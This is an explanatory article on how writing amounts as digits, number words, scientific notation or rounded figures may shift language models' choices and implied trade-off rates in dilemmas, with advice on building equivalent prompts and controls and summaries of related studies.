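# How Number Notation Can Shift Language Model Trade-offs: Digits, Words, Rounding and Scientific Notation

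## Amounts, notations and trade-off rates

A large language model is a program that produces text one short piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them for facts and summaries, but also for judgements that trade one good against another, such as whether a safety measure is worth its cost or which of two public programmes should get the money. Researchers have begun to put such questions to models by the thousand and calculate prices from the answers. Nearly all of these questions contain numbers, which can be written in different ways. A million dollars can appear as 1,000,000, "one million", "1 million" or 10^6. These all mean the same amount, but only testing can show whether a model makes the same choice with each.

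### One dilemma, five notations

A researcher might ask a model to choose between two options, A and B, and reply with a single letter. In one, a government spends 4.2 billion dollars on a health programme that saves 1,000 people from dying. In the other, it keeps the 4.2 billion dollars for other uses, and those people die.

Economists call this format a forced choice. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used it with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. The format prevents the model from hedging, but a question with too little detail can be read in more than one way. If option A mentioned only the lives and option B only the money, a model might treat them as two unrelated pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. Both options in the health dilemma therefore cover the people and the money.

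The dilemma contains two figures, and each has at least five written forms.

| Notation | The money | The lives |
|---|---|---|
| Digits without commas | 4200000000 dollars | 1000 lives |
| Digits with commas | 4,200,000,000 dollars | 1,000 lives |
| Number words | four billion two hundred million dollars | one thousand lives |
| Mixed form | 4.2 billion dollars | 1 thousand lives |
| Scientific notation | 4.2 × 10^9 dollars | 1 × 10^3 lives |

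Scientific notation writes a number as a factor times a power of ten, and programmers often type 4.2 × 10^9 as 4.2e9. Some cells of the table are odd English, since hardly anyone writes "1 × 10^3 lives". That oddness could affect an answer, so a cautious first test keeps the lives written as 1,000 and varies only how the money is written.

The amount is the quantity itself, here 4.2 billion dollars or 1,000 lives, and the notation is its written form. Two strings are notations of the same amount when exact arithmetic turns either into the other. For example, "4.2 billion" and "4,200,000,000" are notations of the same amount because 4.2 times 1,000,000,000 is exactly 4,200,000,000. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) applied the same rule to arithmetic word problems. It allowed a number to be rewritten in scientific notation only if the factor and the power of ten multiply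 back to exactly that number, as 8.23 × 10^3 does for 8230.

### Why a rounded figure is something else

Suppose the programme would save 1,483 people and a civil servant writes 1,500 in the briefing. The rounded figure is a different amount, 17 people higher, rather than another notation for 1,483. If a model then leans further towards paying, it may be responding to the apparent cost per life, which is about 1 per cent lower at the same total cost.

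Rounding also tends to make a number seem approximate. Someone who writes 1,500 may well mean "about 1,500", whereas someone who writes 1,483 has presumably counted. Linguists call this looser reading of round numbers a pragmatic halo. Models may not share it. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) compared model and human interpretations and found striking differences. So if a model chooses differently after an amount is rounded, the cause could be the changed amount or the implied "about", and the choice alone cannot show which.

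Distinguishing rounding from a change of notation requires both the original figure and the rewritten one. If the original was 4,200,000,000 dollars, "4.2 billion dollars" is only a change of notation. If it was 4,213,650,000 dollars, the same words are a rounded figure, and rounding has removed 13,650,000 dollars, enough to save three more lives at 4.2 million dollars each. The phrase "4.2 billion" alone does not give a reader or a model enough information to tell which happened. This complicates test design, because an exact change of notation can still sound approximate.

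### What the model receives

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, pieces that are often a few characters long, rather than working on characters directly. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens.

The number 4200000000 becomes ten tokens if a tokenizer splits it into single digits, and four if it groups the digits in threes. According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), the tokenizer of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, splits numbers mostly digit by digit, while that of Olmo3, from the Allen Institute for AI, works mainly in three-digit groups. If the same amount is written in words, it becomes tokens for ordinary words or parts of words instead of digits.

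### From single choices to a rate

A model usually picks each token partly at random, using probabilities it computes, so the same question can get the answer A on one run and B on the next. Researchers therefore repeat the question and count how often the model gives each answer.

In an example with invented figures, a researcher poses the health dilemma 1,000 times at each of three costs, keeping the number of lives at 1,000 and writing the money in digits. The model funds the programme in 800 runs at 2 billion dollars, 500 runs at 4.2 billion and 200 runs at 6 billion. The indifference point is the amount at which the model chooses each option half the time, which here is 4.2 billion dollars. The trade-off rate is how much of one good counts as equal to a unit of another in the model's choices. Here it is 4.2 billion dollars divided by 1,000 lives, or 4.2 million dollars per life.

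Several published studies use versions of this idea. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between 1,000 dollars now and another sum after 1 to 60 months, and looked for the later sum that the models valued equally. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) had models advise a household on a referendum about water quality. They repeated the vote at ten annual taxes between 20 and 3,000 dollars and defined the household's willingness to pay as the first tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) weighed lives against other lives. One model's probability of acting rose from 0.1 when acting saved one life for every ten lost to 0.6 when it saved ten for every one lost, so its indifference point lies between those ratios.

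A model may have no indifference point. If it pays at every price offered, its choices never cross the halfway mark and no rate can be calculated. Alexander and Kling had roughly this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, which voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes. A rate that holds for 1,000 lives also may not hold for ten, because models can treat large and small stakes differently. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), four recent models became more averse to risk when the gambles grew from 10 dollars to 10 million. Comparisons between notations therefore have to keep the amounts fixed, or an effect of size can be mistaken for an effect of notation.

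With the amounts held still, the researcher can rewrite the money in number words and ask again. Suppose the model now pays in 620 of 1,000 runs at a cost of four billion two hundred million dollars, where it paid in 500 before, and that its indifference point has moved to five billion. The notation shift is the change in a choice probability or a trade-off rate when only the notation changes. As a probability it is 12 percentage points here. As a rate it is the step from 4.2 million to 5 million dollars per life, an increase of about 19 per cent. The "only" in that definition is strict: the order of the options, the surrounding words and the instructions all have to stay where they were. (How to fit such rates properly, with their margins of error, is a statistical problem of its own.)

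### Why the rate should survive a rewrite

Researchers have already published trade-off figures for language models. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* derives the value of several features of a human life from choices that GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, made between pairs of life stories. A reader might naturally take such a number as a fact about what the model values.

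A dollars-per-life figure can be read as the model's price for a life only if it holds when the same amounts are written in another notation. In the invented example, the figure is 4.2 million dollars with digits and 5 million with words. A programme that would save 1,000 people for 4.6 billion dollars, or 4.6 million per life, falls between the two. The model would mostly advise a ministry to decline the programme if the cost were written in digits and to pay for it if the cost were written in words. Neither figure has the better claim to be the model's price for a life, so a researcher would be wrong to publish either without stating the notation used.

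Atta-Duncan's word problems have exact solutions, so when a change in notation changes the answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and the answer key shows which. The health dilemma has no such key. Economists who study stated preferences, meaning what people say in surveys they would pay for goods that no market sells, have faced the same problem for decades, and Alexander and Kling argue that the economists' checks carry over to language models. Two of those checks apply directly to notation. Answers should change in response to relevant differences and ignore irrelevant ones, and different prompts and formats should lead to the same conclusion. Alexander and Kling also treat the model as an adviser to somebody else, which calls for a stricter standard. A person's inconsistent answer may reflect the limits of a human mind, but an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly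 more has made a mistake at a client's expense. The same reasoning applies to an adviser whose recommendation depends on whether the client wrote a number in digits or words.

Changing the notation is also a cleaner test than most. Rewriting 4,200,000,000 dollars as 4.2 × 10^9 dollars changes neither the lives nor the money, so there are fewer legitimate reasons for a model's choice to change. Translation, by contrast, can bring another country's cost of living into the question. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) considered this explanation when a change of language sharply raised the payments some models required for an inconvenience, but found no clear support for it. Converting between currencies changes both the numerals and the unit. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) tried this on prices in Hong Kong dollars, with fairly stable results.

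Whether a shift is large enough to matter depends on the claim. A change of 19 per cent in either valuation would make little difference to a finding that a model values one group's lives ten times as highly as another's, but it could overturn a finding of 1.1 to 1. Stability also proves less than instability does. A model might value lives identically in all five notations and still value them badly, since coherent answers need not be correct, as Alexander and Kling stress of their own tests.

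### Four ways notation could move a choice

The simplest explanation may be that a model receives different notations as different tokens, and its computation depends on those tokens as well as on the amount. In *TokSuite* (2025), models did worse on mathematical and scientific questions when "fifteen" replaced 15, but this test measured accuracy, not choices.

The model may also misread the amount. If it reads 4.2 × 10^9 as 4.2 × 10^8, it will evaluate a programme at a tenth of its real cost. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) includes comparisons such as 5.7 × 10^2 against 580, which can expose this kind of error using only numbers.

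A notation may imply more than the amount itself. For example, "4.2 billion" may suggest "roughly 4.2 billion", and the model may give the cost less weight because it sounds uncertain.

Alternatively, the model may associate the notation with a kind of text. Scientific notation is common in technical reports, so a prompt that resembles one may lead the model to give the detached cost-benefit answer that such a report would contain. This remains a conjecture about the model's choices.

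More than one of these causes can operate at once, and some reflect worse on the model than others. If the model misreads an exponent, it may still weigh lives against money consistently and have only read the number wrong. If it treats a figure as approximate because of how it is written, a careful human adviser might have done the same. A shift caused by the tokens alone is harder to excuse, because neither the stated nor the implied meaning of the message has changed.

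Few studies have directly tested notation on dilemmas like this one. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their models' preferences held up under changes of language, syntax, framing, option labels and surrounding software-engineering text, but none of these checks compared notations for the same amount.

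## Preparing equivalent versions of the same dilemma

To run that missing comparison, a researcher needs prompts that differ only in how an amount is written. Most of the work is clerical, but mistakes are easy to make because two prompts can look equivalent to a human reader and still differ in some small way that changes the model's answer.

### From one value to many strings

The procedure starts from a stored number, which is 4200000000 for the health dilemma. A short program writes this number in each notation by a fixed rule. For scientific notation, it puts a decimal point after the first digit, drops the trailing zeros and sets the exponent to one less than the number of digits in the original number, so 8230 becomes 8.23 × 10^3. The program then inserts each version of the number at the same place in the same sentence.

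A second program reads every string back and compares the result with the stored number. The two programs should not share code, because the same digit-counting mistake in both could go undetected. The comparison also has to be exact, because a check that allows tiny differences may miss a real one. Computers normally store a decimal such as 8.23 only approximately, so Atta-Duncan did the conversions and comparisons with ratios of whole numbers.

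Rewriting the numbers with a fixed rule is cheaper than using a language model, and the results are easier to check. Older models were also unreliable at this task. In *NUMCoT* (2024), ChatGPT converted digits to English words correctly in 98.25 per cent of cases without being shown examples, but Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta, did so in only 45.5 per cent. Current models would probably do much better. Even with a rule, a person should check the output. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, used a script to write arithmetic problems in six regional number formats, then checked every problem by hand. They dropped 55 whose numbers did not fit clearly into one of the formats.

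Exactly equivalent versions must give the same value in the same unit, with the unit worded identically. Putting "dollars" after the figure in every version is safest, because a dollar sign cannot go in front of number words. The implied precision should also stay the same. A scientist would read 8.230 × 10^3 as more precise than 8.23 × 10^3, though both equal 8,230. If a notation can express an amount only by rounding it, that amount has no exactly equivalent version in that notation. If a prompt mentions an amount twice, as the health dilemma does with the money, both mentions must change.

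### Exact forms that nobody would write

The table gives three amounts in each notation and marks the forms that could cause trouble even though they are exact.

| Notation | 12 | 8,230 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits without commas | 12 | 8230 | 1000000 (zeros hard to count) |
| Digits with commas | 12 (no different) | 8,230 | 1,000,000 |
| Digits with points, as in much of Europe | 12 (no different) | 8.230 (ambiguous: 8.23 to an English reader) | 1.000.000 (unnatural in English) |
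| Number words | twelve | eight thousand two hundred thirty (unnatural in a price) | one million |
| Mixed form | 0.012 thousand (unnatural) | 8.23 thousand (unnatural) | 1 million |
| Scientific notation | 1.2 × 10^1 (unnatural, above all for people) | 8.23 × 10^3 (unnatural outside technical text) | 1 × 10^6, or 10^6 (ambiguous if formatting is lost: 106) |
| Scientific notation as typed by programmers | 1.2e1 (unnatural) | 8.23e3 (unnatural outside code) | 1e6 (unnatural outside code) |

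Number words also vary. British writers usually write 8,230 as "eight thousand two hundred and thirty", Americans often leave out the "and", and "eighty-two hundred thirty" is also possible. The rule has to specify one wording to use throughout.

Twelve has only two ordinary notations, "12" and "twelve", while a million has several. If a model declines to fund a programme that saves "1.2 × 10^1 people", it may have taken the prompt for a trick or broken text. Atta-Duncan used number words only for whole numbers from 2 to 12 and scientific notation only for whole numbers with three significant digits, and each appeared in only one kind of problem. His results for words and scientific notation cannot be compared directly because they come from different amounts and different tasks.

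The amounts in a dilemma are therefore best chosen last, after checking which ones read tolerably in every notation being tested. Costs of 2 billion, 4.2 billion and 6 billion dollars pass this check. However, such figures are all fairly round, and roundness can itself be a signal.

### Which figure to rewrite

To compare digits with words, a researcher can rewrite the amount of money, the number of lives or both in the other notation. With the original, this gives four versions in a two-by-two grid.

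| | Money in digits | Money in words |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in digits | 4,200,000,000 dollars; 1,000 lives | four billion two hundred million dollars; 1,000 lives |
| Lives in words | 4,200,000,000 dollars; one thousand lives | four billion two hundred million dollars; one thousand lives |

Writing both the money and the lives in words can hide a large effect. Suppose that number words make any amount count for 10 per cent less in a model's choices. If only the money is in words, the cost counts for less and the indifference point rises from 4.2 billion dollars to about 4.67 billion. If only the lives are in words, it falls to 3.78 billion. If both are in words, the two discounts cancel and the model chooses exactly as it did with digits.

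Rewriting only one figure avoids the cancelling but makes the prompt harder to read, because the model has to relate amounts in two notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, models asked for the larger of two numbers were always right when both numbers had the same notation. The researchers then converted one number of each pair, chosen at random, to scientific notation. Seven small open models scored between 50 and 70 per cent on these mixed pairs, where guessing would score 50. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 94 per cent. The difficulty may be milder in a dilemma, where the model is not asked whether 1,000 is larger than 4.2 billion, and newer models may not have it. Still, a model that struggles with a mixed prompt might default to one of the options, and this would look like a notation shift.

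The full grid can distinguish between the two explanations. The next table shows invented trade-off rates, in millions of dollars per life, for two models. One discounts any amount written in words by 10 per cent. The other pays 10 per cent less only when the prompt mixes notations.

| Version | Model that discounts words | Model that reacts to mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Both figures in digits | 4.20 | 4.20 |
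| Only the money in words | 4.67 | 3.78 |
| Only the lives in words | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Both figures in words | 4.20 | 4.20 |

Researchers who rewrote both figures would find no effect in either model. If they rewrote only the number of lives, they would find the same fall in both models but could not explain it.

Real models might do a bit of each, and a short calculation can divide the effect. The researcher takes the logarithm of each rate and subtracts the logarithm of the all-digits rate, which makes a rise to 4.67 and a fall to 3.78 equal and opposite, at +0.105 and −0.105. The effect of mixing is then

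(change with money in words + change with lives in words − change with both in words) / 2.

The formula gives (0.105 − 0.105 − 0) / 2 = 0 for the model that discounts words, and (−0.105 − 0.105 − 0) / 2 = −0.105 for the other model, which is the 10 per cent fall. It assumes that mixing has the same effect whichever figure is in words, and four versions are too few to test that assumption.

With five notations, the grid has 25 versions. The cautious first test keeps the number of lives written as 1,000 and changes only how the money is written, which covers one row of the grid. A researcher who finds a shift with one notation can then test the remaining versions that use it.

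### Controls

Even with a perfect grid, other explanations remain possible. Researchers can address most of them by swapping the option order, repeating runs, using paraphrases and matching length.

Models often favour a particular option letter or position regardless of the text there. According to *GYROval* (2026), this bias varies from model to model, and neither telling the model that the options have been shuffled nor asking it to reason step by step removes it. Researchers who can access a model only through a company's servers therefore still need to run every version in both orders, even if option order barely changes the average result. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examined how often a model declined to answer questions about social groups. Using one fixed option order misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points,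 yet 7.8 per cent of the individual questions flipped between an answer and an abstention when the options moved. A notation study may use only a handful of dilemmas, so such flips could easily fail to average out.

Swapping the order of the options can hide a model's bias toward one letter. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) put 18 dilemmas to nine models 40 times each, with the labels swapped in half the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time. B stood for opposite choices in the two halves, so the average was exactly 50 per cent, as it would be for a perfectly balanced model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas when it had little room to reason, and on 22 per cent of them when it could reason first.

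If the order of the options is balanced, a model that always picks the same letter will choose each option in 50 per cent of runs, just as an indifferent model would. Suppose a model funds the programme in 80 per cent of runs with digits and in 50 per cent with scientific notation. It may value the lives less in the second case, or the unfamiliar notation may have led it to ignore the content and repeat a letter. The researcher can check by counting, for each notation, how many dilemmas draw the same majority letter in both orders. Won and colleagues calculate that an indifferent model would do this on about a third of dilemmas by chance, so only a higher share suggests that the model is repeating a letter.

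Repeated runs of the identical prompt show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* put each choice between a sure payment and a gamble to the models 50 times. The gamble was worth 10 units of play money on average. The indifference point had a spread (a standard deviation) of 0.312 units for Claude Opus 5 and less than 0.04 for three other recent models, so the noise has to be measured separately for each model. Turning off random sampling does not settle the matter. Atta-Duncan did so and repeated ten prompts, and Mistral Small 4, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, still changed one answer from 33.79 to 33.7925. It also helps to shuffle the repeats among the notations, so that a model update halfway through the study cannot pass for a notation shift. (How many repeats are enough depends on the size of the shift the researcher hopes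 to detect.)

Paraphrases that leave the numerals alone help test whether the model is reacting to rewording in general rather than to notation. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* again offers a good example. It rewrote the scene-setting sentences in styles from legalese to sports commentary and left the text of the options unchanged. Across the most similar 80 per cent of all the rewritten prompts, the indifference point of Claude Opus 5 still varied by up to 0.86 units, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not move at all. A notation shift of half a unit would therefore be unremarkable in Opus 5 but striking in the other two. However, a notation study could not use the whole set as its control group, because some of those prompts change the notation by replacing "50%" with "0.50" or "5 in 10 times".

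Atta-Duncan made a similar comparison by giving models three versions of each of his word problems and counting how often the three answers differed. They differed in 15 of 1,200 cases when the versions were paraphrases, and in 122 when the quantities were rewritten as fractions, percentages or converted units. Those quantity rewrites go beyond notation as defined here, and the task was arithmetic, but the gap shows that rewriting quantities can change a model's answers more often than rewriting the words around them.

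The versions also differ in length. "Four billion two hundred million" takes 32 characters, against 13 for "4,200,000,000" and 11 for "4.2 billion". A longer prompt might change an answer because there is more text, or because the figures are further from the question. Padding the shorter versions with an irrelevant sentence, always in the same place, fixes this by giving all versions the same number of tokens. Tokens are a better measure than characters, but they must be recounted for every tokenizer. The padding could itself affect the choice, so the digits version should run both with and without it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* has ready-made filler, from "It is a Tuesday" to a paragraph about rocks. The two options should also match in length, as they did in the dilemmas of Won and colleagues. In the health dilemma, the money appears in both options, so number words lengthen them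 about equally.

### Reading a notation and answering in it

A model that replies with a single letter only has to read amounts. Some studies instead ask for a figure, such as the most a government should pay to save 1,000 people. The model then also has to write an amount, and a model can read a notation well but write it badly.

Reddy and colleagues separated the ability to calculate from the ability to reproduce a number format. They first accepted answers in any format and then required the format used in the question, such as 922.436,38 for what an American would write as 922,436.38, which lowered accuracy. Describing the format in the prompt made little difference, but showing two worked examples raised performance by 20 to 60 per cent, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in reproducing the format rather than in calculating. They also separately counted answers with the right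 value in the wrong format. A study of trade-offs should do the same, because an amount given in an unexpected notation is still a valid measure of the model's trade-off.

Models also tend to copy the notation they are given. Atta-Duncan's systems often answered in scientific notation when the question used it. If the prompt leaves the reply format open, changing the question's notation can therefore change the answer's notation too, and the researcher cannot tell which change affected the number given. The simple solution is to ask for plain digits in every version. A fuller design varies the two separately, pairing every question notation with every answer notation. Both designs allow an error that single-letter answers avoid, because a model that reads 4.2 × 10^9 and must reply in digits has to convert the number and can get it wrong.

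### Two faulty designs

A researcher might add a version that gives the cost as 420,000,000,000 cents. It would pass the round-trip check because it converts back to exactly 4.2 billion dollars. But the numeral is a hundred times larger because the unit is smaller, and models do not always account for the change of unit. Atta-Duncan's paper *Same Quantity, Different Answer* includes a problem that asks for the total length, in metres, of 11 boards that are each 330 centimetres long. Mistral Small 4 answered 3630 metres, but the correct total is 36.3 metres.

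A unit error like this makes the trade-off rate jump by a power of ten. A model that mistook cents for dollars would reach its indifference point at 4.2 billion cents, or 42 million dollars, which is 42,000 dollars per life instead of 4.2 million. Partial errors are harder to spot. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tested close comparisons such as 110 cm against 1.2 m. For one small model, a formula that used only which number was bigger and which unit was bigger explained 76 per cent of the variation in its preferences. The true difference in length explained 2 per cent, though partly because all the differences in that set were small. A model with these habits might give the large number of cents some extra weight without ignoring the unit, and the resulting shift could be small enough to be mistaken for an effect of notation. A version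 in cents may be worth testing, but it should be labelled separately in the results.

The other fault is in the program that reads the replies. Suppose a researcher asks for the highest acceptable cost and counts a reply as support for the programme if it gives a figure of at least 4.2 billion dollars. In both the digits version and the scientific version, 500 of 1,000 replies do so. But in the scientific version, 200 of those 500 write the figure as "5 × 10^9", which the parser cannot read and the script therefore scores as zero. Support appears to fall from 50 per cent to 30, although the model's answers have not changed. Atta-Duncan's first parser accepted 5e9 but rejected 5 × 10^9, which caused most of the apparent collapse in scientific notation.

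Discarding replies the parser can't read also distorts the results if those replies differ from the rest, for example because the model uses scientific notation only for its largest figures. The sign of either problem is many unread replies under one notation and hardly any under the others. Before the first run, the researcher can test the parser on every form in the table of notations above and confirm that it returns the right number. After the run, the researcher should check the count of unread replies for each notation before looking at any trade-off rate, and somebody should read a sample of those replies.

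## Rounded figures and number words as signals

Two versions of a dilemma can pass all of these checks and still leave different impressions. People may draw conclusions from the form of a number, such as how carefully somebody counted. Language models are trained on human writing, so their responses may also depend on a number's form. A model could then interpret every amount correctly and still choose differently when the notation changes.

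### What the form of a number suggests

Tsvilodub and colleagues open their study of language models with three things Bob might tell a friend about the price of his new kettle. "It cost $48" suggests exactly 48 dollars, "It cost $50" suggests about 50, and "It cost $10000" suggests that Bob feels overcharged. The last is hyperbole, or deliberate exaggeration. The second shows the pragmatic halo, a term from a 1999 article by the linguist Peter Lasersohn for the nearby values that a round number can acceptably stand for.

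A speaker can usually round 52 to "50", but saying "52" when the number is 50 can seem misleading, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt. People round because a simple number is easier to say, because the listener doesn't need more detail and giving it can seem pedantic, or because they don't know the exact value and would rather not commit to one.

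These reasons have different implications for someone reading a briefing. One civil servant may write "1,500 deaths" to keep a sentence short, despite having a complete list of names, while another may write it because nobody has counted. The reader has to guess from the context which is true.

Number words may also suggest exaggeration slightly more than digits do. Someone complaining about the price of a coffee might say it cost "a million dollars", but would be unlikely to write the sum as 1,000,000. This difference may not matter in a serious dilemma about public spending.

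### How a listener gets from the words to the meaning

In 2014, Kao and colleagues turned these intuitions into a mathematical model of a listener. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener understands a sentence by working backwards to the speaker's reasons for choosing it. The simplest version starts with a literal listener, who takes every sentence at face value. A speaker picks the sentence most likely to give that listener the right idea, and a more sophisticated listener infers which meaning would have led the speaker to choose it. This version cannot account for hyperbole because, as Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove in *(RSA)²*, it gives zero probability to any meaning that the literal sense rules out.

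Kao and colleagues got around this by giving the speaker more than one possible goal. Bob may want to tell his friend the price, or he may only want to show that it annoyed him. Suppose, with invented figures, that one kettle in 1,000 costs 10,000 dollars and all the others cost 50. One buyer in ten resents paying 50 dollars, and everybody resents paying 10,000. The friend thinks Bob's two possible goals are equally likely. When Bob says "It cost $10000", the friend can reason as follows:

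1. If Bob wants to convey the price, he says "$10000" only when it is true. If he wants to convey annoyance, "$10000" would convince a literal listener completely and "$50" only to the extent of 10 per cent, so he picks "$10000" with probability 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.91.
2. The probability that the kettle cost 50 dollars, that Bob resents it, that he wants to show it and that he says "$10000" is 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.0454.
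3. The probability that the kettle cost 10,000 dollars and that Bob says so, with either goal, is 0.001 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.91) = 0.00095.
4. The friend can therefore be 0.0454 / (0.0454 + 0.00095) = 98 per cent sure that the kettle cost 50 dollars and that Bob is annoyed.

Explaining halos also requires assuming that a speaker may want to be only roughly right and that a precise number takes slightly more effort to say. Someone who paid 51 dollars and wants to give only a rough idea will then say 50, so anyone who says 51 probably had a reason to be exact.

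Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues replace the speaker's goals with a list of strategies, which for prices are literal speech, hyperbole, understatement and halo. The listener works out what the number would mean under each strategy, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each strategy is. For "1,500 deaths" in a ministry briefing, the listener would give most of the weight to the literal and halo readings and little to hyperbole. An angry social media post might call for different weights.

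### How language models read the same sentences

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the kettle task, along with versions about a watch and a laptop, to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024. For example, they asked each model for the probability that a kettle cost $50 after its buyer said "It cost $47". The researchers asked each question ten times, averaged the answers and compared the averages with the responses of the 120 people who had interpreted such sentences in Kao and colleagues' study.

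The models mostly interpreted the numbers literally. As the stated price rose, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently became more likely to treat it as an exaggeration, and it came closest to the human pattern for the kettle. The other two models treated prices as exaggerations less often than people did.

The researchers compared the probability of the exact stated price with the probability of a price within three dollars of it, for both round and precise numbers. People were slightly more likely to read precise numbers as exact. The models showed a large effect in the opposite direction, reading round numbers as more exact than precise ones. A model with this habit would treat "1,500 deaths" as a more exact figure than "1,483 deaths". A researcher therefore can't assume that a model will treat a round number as approximate just because a person would.

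When the researchers asked the models how likely various prices were, the answers correlated with people's at between 0.89 and 0.93 (1 is a perfect correlation), so a lack of knowledge about prices doesn't explain these results. The researchers then applied the listener formula to each model's own estimates. The table compares how well the resulting interpretations matched people's with how well the model's answers did when it was asked directly or shown a worked example first.

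| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Worked example about the speaker's goals | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Worked example about typical prices | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Worked example covering both | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Model's own estimates in the listener formula | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the models had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it when interpreting a sentence. The evidence supports this, with two reservations. First, the researchers tuned two settings of the formula to the human answers, which gave it an advantage over direct questioning. Second, the example about typical prices and the one covering both explained that a toaster is unlikely to cost 1,000 dollars, so the models may have copied the conclusion that an absurd price is an exaggeration without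 learning to reason about speakers. That would fit the surprising result that the example about typical prices did better than the one covering both.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but some newer models also interpret prices literally. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*CogGym*, 2026) reran 258 psychology experiments, including the price task, on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. In one case, a man says that his new laptop cost 51 dollars. People put only about 19 per cent of their probability on that price and spread the rest over others, including 500 and 1,000 dollars. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 100 per cent on 51 dollars in every run, and GPT-5.2 averaged about 80 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 put at least 90 per cent on it in five of its ten runs and rated all the prices equally in the other five.

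The researchers chose this example because the gap was large, and they describe such cases as illustrative, not representative. Across the whole price experiment, the squared correlation with people's answers was 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.79 for a fresh group of 30 people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordinary correlation was therefore about 0.62, well above Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.37, but this is only a rough sign of progress because the procedures differed.

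Reading numbers literally can be a fault in conversation, but it could be an advantage in a dilemma, because a model that takes every figure at face value should treat "4.2 billion" as no vaguer than "4,200,000,000". Neither study asked models to make a choice that depended on the number, so the evidence covers only interpretation.

### Digits and number words in consumer research

Studies of shoppers have measured choices directly, but only in people. In *Are “10 Grams of Protein” Better than “Ten Grams of Protein”?* (2024), Romero, Craig and colleagues report that people respond more favourably to claims written in digits than to the same claims in number words. Their evidence for this "number format effect" comes from six experiments, two online advertising campaigns and an analysis of a large existing dataset.

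*Write “10” not “ten”*, an article in the marketing newsletter Science Says, reports some of the effect sizes. A Facebook advertisement about skin cancer had a 93.1 per cent higher click rate with "1 out of 5 Americans" than with "One out of Five Americans". The campaign produced 386 clicks from 26,518 showings. If the showings were split equally, the click rates were about 1.9 per cent with digits and 1.0 per cent with words. People were also 9.5 per cent more likely to find a review helpful if its summary used "5 stars" instead of "Five Stars", and 28.7 per cent more likely to buy an energy bar from a company with a bad reputation if its protein content was given as "10" grams instead of "ten".

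Romero and colleagues argue that people expect to see quantities in digits and respond better to a message that does this because the format gives them a sense of "feeling right". The USF Muma College of Business (2026), where one of the researchers works, stresses in *Why “10” beats “Ten” in winning consumer trust* that people understand number words perfectly well, so misunderstanding explains little of the effect. The effect is stronger when the source of a claim is less credible, which makes sense if people rely on superficial cues when they don't know whom to trust.

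In her dissertation, *An Altered Sense of Magnitude* (2016), Romero tested whether "6" and "six" lead to different judgements because digits encourage more systematic thinking or because digits are easier to process. Rounding can also produce a feeling of rightness. Wadhwa and Zhang (2015) found that round prices changed how people evaluated products, and that the effect depended on whether feelings or deliberate thought drove the decision.

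None of this research involved language models. A model could show a similar preference without feeling anything, because its training text might contain more digits in trustworthy documents and more number words in casual ones. But the consumer studies used small numbers such as 2, 6 and 10, and Science Says cautions that larger numbers could have a different effect. For example, "four billion two hundred million dollars" is harder to take in than "ten grams".

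Even if the effect did carry over, its direction in the health dilemma would depend on which figure was in digits. Digits would favour the programme if they made the number of lives more convincing, and count against it if they made the cost more convincing. A researcher could test whether trust explains the notation shift by attributing the figures to an audited national register in half the runs and to an anonymous leaflet in the other half. If it does, the shift should be larger with the leaflet.

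### How much of a shift rounding can explain

Rounding changes the amount as well as the form, but the change in amount is easy to calculate. In the civil servant's briefing, the programme prevents 1,483 deaths. Rounding to 1,500 raises that figure by 17, or 1.1 per cent. Rounding to the nearest thousand, 1,000, lowers it by 483, or 33 per cent.

Suppose a model's choices imply a value of 4.2 million dollars per life, however many lives are at stake. The programme's value is then proportional to the number of deaths it prevents, so the indifference point should change by the same percentage as that number.

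| Deaths prevented, as written | Change in amount | Expected indifference point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,483 | none | 6.23 billion dollars |
| 1,500 | +1.1% | 6.30 billion dollars |
| 1,000 | −33% | 4.20 billion dollars |

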